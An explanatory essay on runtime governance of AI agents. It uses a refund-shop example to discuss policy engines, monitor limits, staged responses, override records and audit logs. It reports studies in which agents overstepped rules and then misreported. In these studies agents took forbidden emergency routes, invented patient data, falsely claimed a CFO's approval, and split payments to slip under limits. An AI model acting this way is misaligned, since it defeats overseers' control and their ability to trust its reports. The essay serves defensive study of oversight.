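The researchers gave these tasks to 12 open models. When the user stated the rule in the request, the agents broke it in 4.7% of runs. When the rule was instead in an internal document that the request pointed to, they broke it in 32.2%. Many agents have instructions to keep going until the job is done, so the researchers also added such an instruction and made agents that stopped early continue, up to six times. The rates then rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

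The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under the order to keep going, the rule had appeared in what the agent read before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. On the grant task, Google's Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign in the name of an authorised signatory, but the tool rejected this. After a second reminder to continue, it noted that the emergency route was only for payments that a bank had returned, then used it anyway. Its final report described this as following the documentation.

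Under the same order, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so a shop can reduce the risk a good deal through its choice of model. These rates probably overstate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, since most real tasks can be finished honestly. The study did not test any proprietary models.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested proprietary models and gave them performance targets. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model treated the test results of 25 other patients as data entry errors and overwrote them with invented values that met the cut-off. Claude Opus 4.7 violated no constraints in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 violated constraints in 21.2% of runs and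 Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Nine of the 12 models did so in at least a quarter of their runs.

Language models judged these runs and no person checked their verdicts, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models did not reliably commit fewer violations. GPT-5.5's violation rate was more than three times that of GPT-5.1, which was 6.3%. Explaining the rules more clearly might not have helped much, because the models usually identified their violations when later asked to judge their own conduct. GPT-5.5, for example, rated 14 of its 17 violations unethical.

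Instructions prevent most violations, but not reliably enough to enforce a strict limit. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to tempt an agent into breaking a policy. The model broke the policy more than 98% of the time when it had not seen the policy, and 14.77% of the time when the policy was in its prompt.

### A check between the agent and the money

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described what computer scientists now call a reference monitor. This component must check every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, resist tampering, and be small enough to test and analyse completely.

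A policy engine can play this role for an AI agent. It sits outside the AI system, compares each proposed action with the rules, and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. In the refund shop, the engine would hold the key to the payment service and the agent would have none, because a check protects only if every action goes through it. When the agent proposes to pay a customer £90, the engine checks the payment against R1, R2 and R3, then pays, refuses or asks the manager.

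To resist tampering, the engine needs protected code, and it should read the purchase date from the order system rather than from the agent's summary. It also needs its own evidence of approvals. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, an agent running on Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B falsely noted on a regulatory return that the chief financial officer had approved it by email, then submitted the return with an override option. Under R2, the approval therefore has to come from the manager's own login.

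In that study, agents most often got around the rules by using override options. In 52 of the 178 violations that a language model classified for the researchers, the agent found the normal route blocked and took an emergency option that only required it to state a reason. A refund engine may need an emergency option too, but the agent must not be able to use it alone.

Enforcing R1, R2 and R3 would take perhaps a few dozen lines of code, which a competent programmer could check in an afternoon. Some developers use a second language model as the guard instead. That may be the only practical choice for rules about tone or harassment, but it doesn't meet Anderson's last condition, because nobody can predict how the model will respond to every input.

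### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. Such a monitor sees each step just before the program takes it but has no information about later steps. The paper shows that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid something bad from ever happening.

The monitor can check only the steps taken so far, so it can stop a forbidden run in time only if some step breaks the rule whatever happens afterwards. In R3, one such step is the payment that would take the day's total from £940 to £1,030. A rule of this kind can depend on everything the program has done before, such as the history-based access rules in Basin et al. (2012). R2 also qualifies, since the manager's approval has to come before the payment.

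Now suppose the shop adds a rule that every customer with a valid claim must eventually get her money. The agent never takes a step that breaks this rule, because it might still pay tomorrow. Stopping the agent would only guarantee that the customer goes unpaid. A deadline doesn't fully solve the problem. If the agent has 14 days to pay, it breaks the rule when the fourteenth day ends, and the monitor can't prevent the day from ending.

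Later researchers showed that a monitor that can add or suppress actions can enforce more limits than one that can only stop the program. For instance, the refund engine could pay the customer itself on day 13, but it would then have to decide whether her claim was valid, which was the agent's job.

Some rules concern how one run compares with another. The shop might require the agent to treat a customer as it would have treated her under a different name. Monitoring her conversation can't show whether the agent has broken this rule, because the conversation under the other name never took place. To check, someone has to rerun the case or compare many decisions afterwards.

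Schneider's result also shows that the shop's limits are one-sided. The engine can guarantee that nobody gets a refund after day 30, but not that a customer who asks on day 29 will get one. An agent that refused every request would never break R1, R2 or R3.

### Three payments of £180

Enforceable rules differ in how much the monitor has to know. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe each policy as a function of four inputs:

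π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, and s is the action it proposes. P is the path, the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far on the task. Σ is the shared state, which holds facts the engine has collected about all the organisation's agents. The number is the probability that the action would break the policy, and for most rules it is 0 or 1. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It comes partly from Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine.

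Suppose a customer returns three coffee machines in one conversation and the agent proposes to refund £180 for each. R2 requires a manager's approval for refunds totalling more than £200 to one customer in a day.

| Proposed payment | Check on the single payment | Customer's total for the day | Check on the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First £180 | Allow | £180 | Allow |
| Second £180 | Allow | £360 | Ask the manager |
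| Third £180 | Allow | £540 | Ask the manager |

The check on single payments allows all £540 through, because no payment exceeds £200. The check on the path detects the breach at the second payment, before the money leaves.

Even the path isn't enough if the customer starts a new conversation for each machine. Kaptein and colleagues define a path as the steps of a single task, so each conversation would begin with an empty path. The engine then has to keep her daily total in the shared state and update it promptly. If the three requests arrive in the same second, the engine could read a total of £0 each time and allow all three payments. To prevent this, it can add £180 to the total as soon as it allows a payment, without waiting for the money to leave. Kyvvu's own engine doesn't keep the shared state perfectly up to date while several agents are running, and Kaptein and colleagues concede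 that it may therefore miss some violations.

They also give a harder example from finance. An advisory agent at a bank has read about a pending deal and passes a task to an agent on the trading side, which must not know about the deal. Both agents stay within their own permissions, so only an engine that sees what each has read can detect the breach.

Ordinary access control is a special case of the function. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if the agent may perform that type of action and 1 otherwise. The refund agent may use the payment tool, so access control returns 0 for all three payments. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) also uses refunds to show the limits of permissions. A permission to pay refunds up to a certain amount doesn't determine whether a particular refund needs a manager, or whether the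 company has suspended refunds at the time.

A prompt is not a case of the function. Writing R2 into the agent's instructions makes a breach less likely, as Claude Sonnet 5's results showed, but the instruction doesn't evaluate the proposed payment or stop it. Kaptein and colleagues' abstract lists prompts among the special cases, but the body of the paper excludes them, and its argument is more convincing.

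### What a score of 0.28 means

The function can also return numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the engine gives a £90 refund a score of 0.2 on a rule against paying anyone but the buyer, and 0.1 on a rule against refunding the same order twice. Kaptein and colleagues combine such scores with the formula

v = 1 − Π(1 − π)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the policies. The refund has a 0.8 chance of keeping the first rule and a 0.9 chance of keeping the second. Multiplying these gives 0.72, so v is 0.28, which Kaptein and colleagues interpret as the probability that the payment breaks at least one rule.

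That is correct only if the two violations are independent, meaning that knowing about one doesn't change the chance of the other. The paper doesn't state this condition, and it will often be false, because someone who takes over a customer's account may well try to claim a second refund on an old order. The true probability would be 0.2 if every double refund also went to the wrong person, and 0.3 if the two errors never occurred together.

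With only two rules, the formula can't be far wrong. With ten rules that each score 0.1, it gives 0.65, while the true probability could be anything from 0.1 to 1. If all ten rules react to the same new card number, the true probability would be close to 0.1, and the engine might block a refund that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that a large set of policies can have this effect.

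The individual scores may not be probabilities either. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies, an agent that wants to send data outside the organisation gets a score equal to the highest sensitivity level it has touched, divided by the maximum level. Touching level 3 data on a scale of 5 gives 0.6, but this doesn't mean that six in ten such messages break the rule. In Kyvvu's engine the scores indicate how serious a concern is, and Kaptein and colleagues call the lack of calibration the central open problem. Calibrating the scores would take many records in which people have marked the real violations.

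They also propose that an organisation set a risk budget, a cap on the expected number of violations across all its agents, and do as much useful work as it can within that cap. The budget counts each task's score at its final step, which seems to be a mistake. If the agent sends a doubtful refund and then a polite email, the email breaks no rule, so the task can end with a score of 0. A shop would do better to count the highest score from any step.

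For limits like R1, R2 and R3, the shop can avoid this arithmetic. Kaul and colleagues' engine collects separate verdicts from the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does on the receiving website, then applies the strictest. A refusal is stricter than a request for review, which is stricter than permission. If R2 sends a £90 refund to the manager and R3 forbids it, the engine refuses the refund.

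### Where each rule belongs

Many rules don't belong in a policy engine. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, April 2026) proposes four questions for deciding where to place a requirement. The questions give very different results for R1 and for an instruction to treat customers fairly.

| Question | R1: refund only within 30 days | "Treat customers fairly" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can software observe the relevant event before the action? | Yes, both dates are in the order system | Rarely, because unfairness usually shows only across many decisions |
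| Is the rule precise enough for software to decide? | Yes, by subtraction | No, people disagree about what is fair |
| Can a check step in early enough without defeating the task? | Yes, just before the payment | No, a pattern emerges only after the decisions |
| Can someone reconstruct the evidence later? | Yes | Partly, if the shop keeps its records |
| Where the rule belongs | In the policy engine | In later audits and with human judgement |

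A rule is a candidate for enforcement at run time, while the agent is working, only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. If any answer is no but the evidence survives, the rule belongs mainly in a later audit. People have to judge requirements whose meaning is in dispute. If nobody can observe or reconstruct the event, the organisation has to deal with the problem when it designs or buys the system.

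Koch and Wellbrock use the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. They would enforce at run time a rule that large purchases need approval, but leave the fair ranking of suppliers to human judgement and audits. They also warn against run-time enforcement of unsuitable rules, since blocking every supplier outside the catalogue would also stop a legitimate emergency purchase.

A broad requirement can often be split into parts handled at different stages. When designing the system, the shop could withhold customers' names from the agent, although an address or writing style may still reveal someone's background. An auditor could compare refund rates between groups every month. The first report would show the gap in the earlier example, where the agent refunded 40 of 100 customers in one group and 10 of 100 in another. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable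 and what could justify it.

The test's main weakness is that it requires a yes or no when the accurate answer may be "mostly". Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that the answers involve judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether different people would place the same rule in the same category. A companion paper, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026), adds the useful question of whether a mistake can be undone. A late refund to a stranger's card may be impossible to recover, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refused can still get her money next week. The engine should therefore stop doubtful payments before they are made, and an auditor can look for wrongful refusals later.

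Researchers who study groups of software agents distinguish regimentation, which blocks a forbidden act beforehand, from sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing Embodied Agents*). Sanctioning leaves room for exceptions that the rule's author didn't foresee, but it comes too late to protect the first victim.

### How well the checks work

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a simple language for writing such checks. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm. R2 would fit this form, with a condition on the customer's daily total. *AgentSpec* was tested on agents that run code, control robots and drive cars.

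Most published results are hard to compare. *AgentSpec* and three similar systems each came with its own benchmark, and most of these tests involve attacks on the agent, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). Koch and Wellbrock report that ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of violations on its own benchmark. ToolSafe reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. A shop's concern with R2 is more ordinary, since most customers who ask for three refunds aren't attacking the agent.

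Even the number of blocked actions can be misleading, because an engine that refused everything would block every violation. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) therefore reports separately how often agents propose a violation, how often one takes effect, and how often agents complete the task safely. In its tests, a guard with fixed rules blocked the violations that its rules could express, but the agents sometimes kept proposing them.

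Guards that are trained models let more violations through. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a guard trained on policy decisions allowed 8.22% of the violations put to it, while Claude Sonnet 5 committed 14.77% when it had to police itself. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the guard judged a fixed set of proposed actions while Claude acted freely. Still, the guard missed about one violation in twelve, which is too many for a limit like R3 that a line of code can enforce.

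Fixed checks can help only when agents propose something the checks forbid. *SOCpilot* (2026) applied them to plans that language models had written for responding to security incidents. The checks removed steps that needed approval and improved the plans' precision in every configuration, without reducing how much of the task the plans covered. All the violations concerned approvals, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the other kinds of rule help.

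By contrast, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found that its checks had no significant effect on tau2-bench, a test of agents in customer service. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks could raise the number of tasks agents completed, because some violations damaged records in ways the agent couldn't repair. The refund agent might cause similar damage if it paid out on the wrong order and marked that order as refunded, because it would then reject the real buyer's claim.

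These results suggest that precise checks need not prevent many tasks from being completed, though a badly written rule could. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule without letting it block anything, so that the organisation can see which actions it would have stopped.

Checks before an action give less protection when the action takes time. Qin and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated robot trials. Their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions beforehand, and other systems that checked in advance did about as well. But when conditions changed after a robot had started, robots without continuous monitoring always carried on unsafely. Monitoring during the action cut this to 22.2% of cases. A card payment is nearly instantaneous, so a check just before it covers most of the risk.

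The checks take very little time. In a small test by its developers, *AgentWall* (2026), an engine for agents that run on a personal computer, took 0.198 milliseconds on average to decide, while the actions it checked typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. In one case it blocked a deletion that it should have referred to the user. Using a language model as the guard instead would add a full model call to every action.

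The longer delays come from waiting for human approval and from engine failures. A customer owed £210 may wait all weekend for the manager to approve the refund under R2. If the engine fails, the shop must either stop all refunds or let the agent pay them unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping refunds where a regulator requires the limit, so a fault in a few dozen lines of code could delay every refund.

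## What should happen as a limit is approached?

Suppose the refund shop enforces R3, its daily ceiling of £1,000, only with a hard stop in the payment tool. By three o'clock one Saturday the agent has paid out £960, and nobody at the shop has noticed that this is unusual. The shop owes the next customer £90. The agent tells her that the money is on its way, marks her order as refunded and calls the payment tool, which blocks the payment. She doesn't get her money, and if she complains, the agent will see that her order is already marked as refunded. The tool will also block any other refund over £40 that day, even a valid one.

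A hard stop can also come too late. The fraudster with eleven accounts takes £990 in £90 refunds without ever reaching R3. An alert set at £500 would have gone off at the sixth payment. Nuclear plants and trading firms faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and both now respond in stages.

### Layers of limits at a nuclear plant

Every nuclear power plant in the United States runs under technical specifications, a set of limits and conditions attached to its licence. The eCFR's *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) defines several kinds. Safety limits set bounds on quantities, such as pressure, to protect the physical barriers around the plant's radioactive material. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees.

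The operator must set automatic devices to correct the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, the model specifications for one common type of reactor, sets the safety limit for cooling water pressure at 2,735 pounds per square inch, though a plant may have its own figure. These reactors normally run at about 2,235, and a typical one shuts down automatically at about 2,385, which leaves time for the shutdown to take effect before the pressure reaches the limit.

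Limiting conditions for operation mostly concern equipment. If a safety pump breaks, the pressure may still be normal, but the plant has lost some of its protection. In one of the NRC's examples, the operator has seven days to repair a broken subsystem. If the repair isn't finished by then, the plant must be in hot standby, with the reactor shut down but still hot, within 6 hours and in cold shutdown within 36. Some plants may calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, from the current risk.

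When the specifications don't cover a situation, the operator must by default start shutting down within an hour, then reach hot standby within 7 hours and cold shutdown within 37. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, calls the equivalent provision for another reactor type one of the most important in the specifications. The model specifications define even "immediately" as without delay "and in a controlled manner".

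The refund shop could copy much of this. R3 would be the safety limit, and the agent would automatically stop paying refunds somewhere below it. If the order system that supplies purchase dates broke down, the agent could keep collecting claims for a few hours but not pay them. The shop would have trouble copying the way plants choose their numbers. A plant's specifications come from a safety analysis, and the operator has to submit a summary of the reasons for them, whereas the £1,000 in R3 may be somebody's guess.

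### Price collars and kill switches

Trading algorithms can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the UK also kept, therefore requires controls at several points. Before sending an order, firms must apply the checks in Article 15, which appears in Better Regulation's *Pre-trade controls on order entry*. Price collars automatically block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and other limits stop orders of unusually large value or volume. The collars must apply both to each order and over a period of time, much as R2 applies to a customer's total for the day.

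During trading, the firm must have real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading or a breach of the earlier limits, and afterwards it must monitor the risks it has taken on. The regulation also requires the system to switch off an algorithm that has repeated its strategy a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on.

As a last resort, a firm can use its kill function to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market where it trades. It can't reverse completed trades. To cancel only the faulty orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires exchanges to have arrangements for managing volatility, suspending a member's access and cancelling trades, so an exchange can stop a firm whose own controls have failed.

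### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a limit was not connected to anything and several controls did not exist. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades and signaled Power Peg to stop, and didn't retest the function. When Knight installed the new code in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers.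 Nobody checked the installation, because Knight had no procedure that required it.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent order after order without counting what it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

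Several controls could have stopped this earlier:

- Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, starting at 8:01, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times as much.
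- The monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.
- A cap on prices did exist, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and no guidance for staff in an emergency.

Senior staff at Knight saw the position growing soon after the opening. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading and, while doing so, removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those too. A kill switch might not have helped much, because someone would still have had to decide to use it. An automatic stop would have helped, and Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Knight paid $12 million to settle, in what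 the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have such controls.

An AI agent could go wrong in less obvious ways than Power Peg, which was ordinary software with a simple fault. But Knight's worst problems had nothing to do with how the program made decisions. A refund shop whose R3 exists only on a dashboard is in the same position as Knight.

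### Slowing down near the limit

Control engineers, who write the software that steers robots and cars, have a condition that tightens gradually as a system gets close to a limit. Let h be the remaining margin. For R3, h is £1,000 minus whatever the shop has paid out that day, and the limit holds as long as h is not negative. The condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the shop chooses. Engineers call this the discrete control barrier condition, "discrete" because it applies step by step. If γ is 0.2, each payment has to leave at least 80% of the margin, so it can use up at most 20%.

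| Payment | Margin before | Most the agent may pay | Margin after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | £1,000 | £200 | £800 |
| Second | £800 | £160 | £640 |
| Third | £640 | £128 | £512 |

The margin can't become negative, because each payment must leave at least 80% of it. If the agent always pays as much as it can, the margin after n payments is £1,000 × 0.8ⁿ, or about £107 after ten. If γ is 1, the condition becomes h(next) ≥ 0, which is the hard stop. A smaller γ makes the agent slow down earlier.

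The fraudster with eleven accounts would now get seven refunds of £90, a total of £630 instead of £990. These refunds leave a margin of £370 and a maximum payment of £74, so the eighth claim doesn't go through automatically.

Refusing payments on the basis of the same arithmetic would be unfair to honest customers. Someone with a valid claim for £180 would be paid at ten in the morning but refused at three in the afternoon. A payment that fails the condition should therefore go to a person or wait.

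The agent could also get around the condition by splitting payments. With a margin of £512 it can't pay £180 at once, but it can pay £102 and then £78. The shop can prevent this by capping the total paid in each hour at 20% of the margin at the start of that hour.

The condition also requires the engine to determine how an action will change the margin before the action happens, which is easy for a payment and hard for a program that the agent has just written. There must also always be some permitted action. The refund agent can always pay nothing, but a car that is already too close to the one in front may not be able to brake hard enough, so engineers have to include the braking distance when they define h.

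### From a warning to withdrawn permission

The policy engine has more choices than to allow a payment, block it or ask a person. For R3, the shop might choose these responses:

| Response | When | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | Payments pass £500 | The manager gets an alert and refunds continue |
| Slow | An hour's payments would use more than a fifth of the margin | The engine holds the rest until the next hour |
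| Ask a person | Payments pass £700 | The manager decides on each refund |
| Hand over | Payments pass £900 | An employee takes over open conversations, with their history |
| Stop safely | The next payment would pass £1,000 | The agent finishes or reverses any half-done work and tells customers when they will hear back |
| Withdraw permission | Money leaves without the engine's approval | The shop revokes the agent's credentials |

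Some situations call for skipping steps. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for a person to approve them first. The engine has to stop a system like that and ask a person afterwards. Asking for approval is also a weak safeguard if the manager approves nearly everything, as people who see many correct requests tend to do.

Kaptein and colleagues group the responses into passing, steering and blocking. When the engine steers, it pauses the agent and saves the path so far. It then either adds a reminder to the agent's context, asks for approval or alerts a responsible person. One of their sample policies limits how long an agent can run, using a score that rises steadily with each step and reaches 1 at a set maximum number of steps. The organisation chooses the scores at which the engine steers or blocks.

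One risk of reminders is that an agent that learns it has £74 left could split its next payment to fit. Kaptein and colleagues assume that today's agents don't plan around the engine in this way, but call the assumption fragile, especially for an agent with long-term memory that can see its own scores. It seems safer to send warnings to people and tell the agent only what it needs for its next step.

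Stopping safely depends on the sequence of steps. In the opening example, the agent should have reserved the £90 before it promised anything or changed the order, so that a refusal would have left nothing to undo.

Qin and colleagues tested staged responses on simulated robots. Their system can slow a robot down, pause it, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. It recovered from 90.7% of failures, and in a separate test, removing the component that manages recovery cut the rate from 93.0% to 31.1%. Returning to an earlier state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions can't be reversed. The system also detected only 61.3% of violations that arose while a robot was moving and 24.8% of violations in which a person came too close. These detection rates are weak evidence of how the system would perform on real robots, because the researchers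 set the chance of detection themselves, at 60% on average.

### Who may override a limit

A manager's approval under R2 isn't really an override, because R2 provides for it. Lifting R3 would be an override, and only the owners, who set R3, should be able to do that.

The EU trading rules have a good model for overriding a limit. A firm may still send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the order and a designated person has to authorise it, so a trader can't approve his own. The rules for nuclear plants are stricter, because only the NRC can authorise a restart after a plant exceeds a safety limit.

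Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and forty customers ask for refunds on the same Saturday. A useful record of the override would state that at 15:10, with £960 paid under R3, version 2, the owner raised the ceiling from £1,000 to £4,000 until midnight, for that kettle only, because of the recall. The engine should write this record before the new ceiling takes effect. Without an expiry time, the higher ceiling would stay in force until someone lowered it. If the owner raises the ceiling every Saturday, the records will show that £1,000 is too low.

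Kaptein and colleagues add each human decision to the agent's path, so that later checks can take it into account. In Qin and colleagues' design, the person sees the proposed action, the reason for the escalation and the risk, and the system logs the decision. They tested this step with random approvals and no human participants, so the test shows only that the system blocks unapproved requests.

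### When the check itself fails

When the policy engine crashes, the shop can fail closed, which stops all refunds, or fail open, which lets the agent pay refunds unchecked. Failing closed is better for payments. Kaptein and colleagues recommend having backup engines and blocking any request the engine doesn't answer within a time limit.

Stopping is not always safe. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling has to keep running. The NRC's model specifications allow a running reactor an hour to bring excess pressure back under the safety limit, but a reactor that has shut down gets only five minutes, because its steel may be colder and more brittle. Under 10 CFR 50.36, a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel must shut down the affected process if it exceeds a limit and can't correct it, unless the shutdown would further reduce the margin of safety. An AI agent that adjusts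 a patient's drip would need a similar exception that sets the drip to a safe default rate instead of stopping it.

The choice can also differ between actions. When the engine is down, the refund agent could still look up orders and answer questions while employees make urgent payments by hand. The nuclear repair times are another middle course, where the plant keeps running for a limited period because backup equipment still works.

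A check can also fail without anyone noticing. Nuclear operators must test their protective equipment on a schedule, and in the NRC's example of the most common kind of test, the interval is 12 hours. If an automatic safety system doesn't work as required, the operator must notify the NRC and record the cause, even if the plant never exceeded a safety limit. The shop could send its engine a fake request for £1,001 every morning and treat anything but a refusal as an emergency.

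### Rules with no distance to measure

All of this depends on knowing how close the limit is. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must be honest with customers, and on day 29 the agent tells a customer that her 30 days ended yesterday. The message before it may have been entirely true, and the agent's distance from a lie can't be measured the way its distance from a limit in pounds can. Without a margin h, the barrier condition can't be applied, and the shop can't set a warning at half the distance.

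*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies the barrier condition to text, using a score in place of the missing distance. A second model scores what the language model has written so far, and the system allows only continuations that don't lower the score too quickly. The paper reports that this reduced the number of interventions needed. The mathematical guarantee covers only the score, so if the second model gives a false sentence a high score, the condition allows that sentence.

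Another approach estimates the probability of a future violation. Wang and colleagues' *Pro2Guard* (2025) learns from recorded runs how often each situation leads to a violation, and intervenes when the estimated probability passes a threshold. In tests with simulated household robots, it intervened early on up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks when the threshold was low. In driving tests, it predicted every collision and traffic violation, up to 38 seconds ahead. Software can recognise a collision, so it can count how often one follows a given situation. But to estimate the probability of dishonesty this way, people would first have to label thousands of conversations as honest or dishonest, and they would disagree about some of them.

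The most direct attempt to detect dishonesty uses the model's internal activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector on Llama 3.3 70B and set it to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat. It caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests, which used scenarios designed to produce deception, but they still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. Even if it were as accurate in the shop, and two of 1,000 messages a day were deceptive, it would flag about ten honest messages along with them. It would probably also miss the message on day 29 if the agent had misread the date, because that would be a mistake rather than deception.

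Kaptein and colleagues note that scores for single steps can miss an agent's behaviour drifting over weeks, because each step may be close enough to normal to pass. They suggest comparing scores across many runs, but this requires a baseline and a decision about how much drift is too much.

The shop can still measure some of what it means by honesty. Before a message goes out, software can compare every date and amount in it with the order system. Each message either passes or fails, but the shop can count the failures. If it allows at most five per thousand messages, it has a margin again and can warn the manager at two and hand conversations to employees at four. The count does not include misleading messages whose dates and amounts are all correct, such as one that leaves out the customer's legal right to return faulty goods.

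## What must the record contain, and why should anyone believe it?

A policy engine can stop a bad payment, but the shop must also be able to explain afterwards why it made or refused a payment. Suppose the manager approves, under R2, the £90 refund that brings one customer's total for the day to £210. A month later, the owners want to know why the shop paid the same customer twice in one day. The answer depends on what the shop's software recorded at the time, and how far the owners can trust that record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

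### Event log, reasoning trace, decision record

An event log lists what the software did, in order. For the £90 refund, one line might show that the agent called the payment tool at 14:31:42 and that the call succeeded. Developers keep such logs mainly to find faults. This line wouldn't show the owners which rules applied or who approved the payment.

A reasoning trace is a stored copy of the model's chain of thought, such as "bought 12 days ago, R1 allows 30". The trace may not show why the refund went out.

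A decision record holds what a forum needs to judge one decision. Much of it can come from the event log, but the software has to store some of it at the moment of the decision, because the day's totals and the current version of R2 will change. The record for the £90 refund could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 7 March 2026: proposed 14:05:12, approved 14:31:40, paid 14:31:42 | Nobody can show that the approval came before the payment |
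| Agent and model version | Refund agent 3.2, the exact model, version 14 of its instructions | The shop can't find other decisions by the same version |
| Rules and versions | R1 version 2, R2 version 1, R3 version 2 | A correct approval may look wrong under a later R2 |
| Evidence available | Bought 23 February, from the order system; £120 already refunded to her today and £340 to all customers; her message | A misread date looks the same as a misapplied rule |
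| Proposed action | Pay £90 to the card used for order 48213 | The money may have gone to a card that nobody approved |
| Verdict | R1 allow, R2 ask the manager, R3 allow; combined, ask the manager | Nobody can see why the manager got involved |
| Approver | The manager, through her own login, with a copy of the screen she saw | Nobody can check R2 |
| Result | Payment service confirmed £90, with its reference number | The shop may believe it paid when it didn't |
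| Responsible party | Head of customer service | The owners don't know whom to ask |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why gaps in this list matter. An auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record can't settle the question. If the log format has no field for the approver, the record can't settle whether the agent complied with R2 on any refund above £200, however many other events the shop logs.

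Official drafts still have such gaps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft standard from an IETF working group that lists seven minimum fields for an agent's log. They include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent asked to pay a refund, but not which card it named. The sample receipt that Kaul and colleagues give for their policy engine names the version of the owner's rules, but it ends at the verdict "review" and the need for human approval. Someone would have to link it to a later entry to learn whether anybody approved the action and what happened next.

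### Running the decision again

An auditor could check the record of an ordinary program's decision by rerunning the program on the same inputs and seeing whether it reaches the same decision. This method often doesn't work with a language model.

A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text, usually with some randomness. Developers can turn the randomness off, but the answers may still differ, because the provider processes many customers' requests together and the way it groups them slightly changes how numbers are rounded. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software that caused the differences, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone who controls the software can therefore replay an answer exactly, but a shop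 that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't have that control.

By the time of the complaint, the provider may also have withdrawn or changed the model, and the data will have changed. If the shop reruns the £90 refund in April, the order system will show that the kettle has already been refunded, and the agent will rightly refuse. To avoid this, the shop has to store a copy of what the agent read, because a pointer to the order would lead to the current version.

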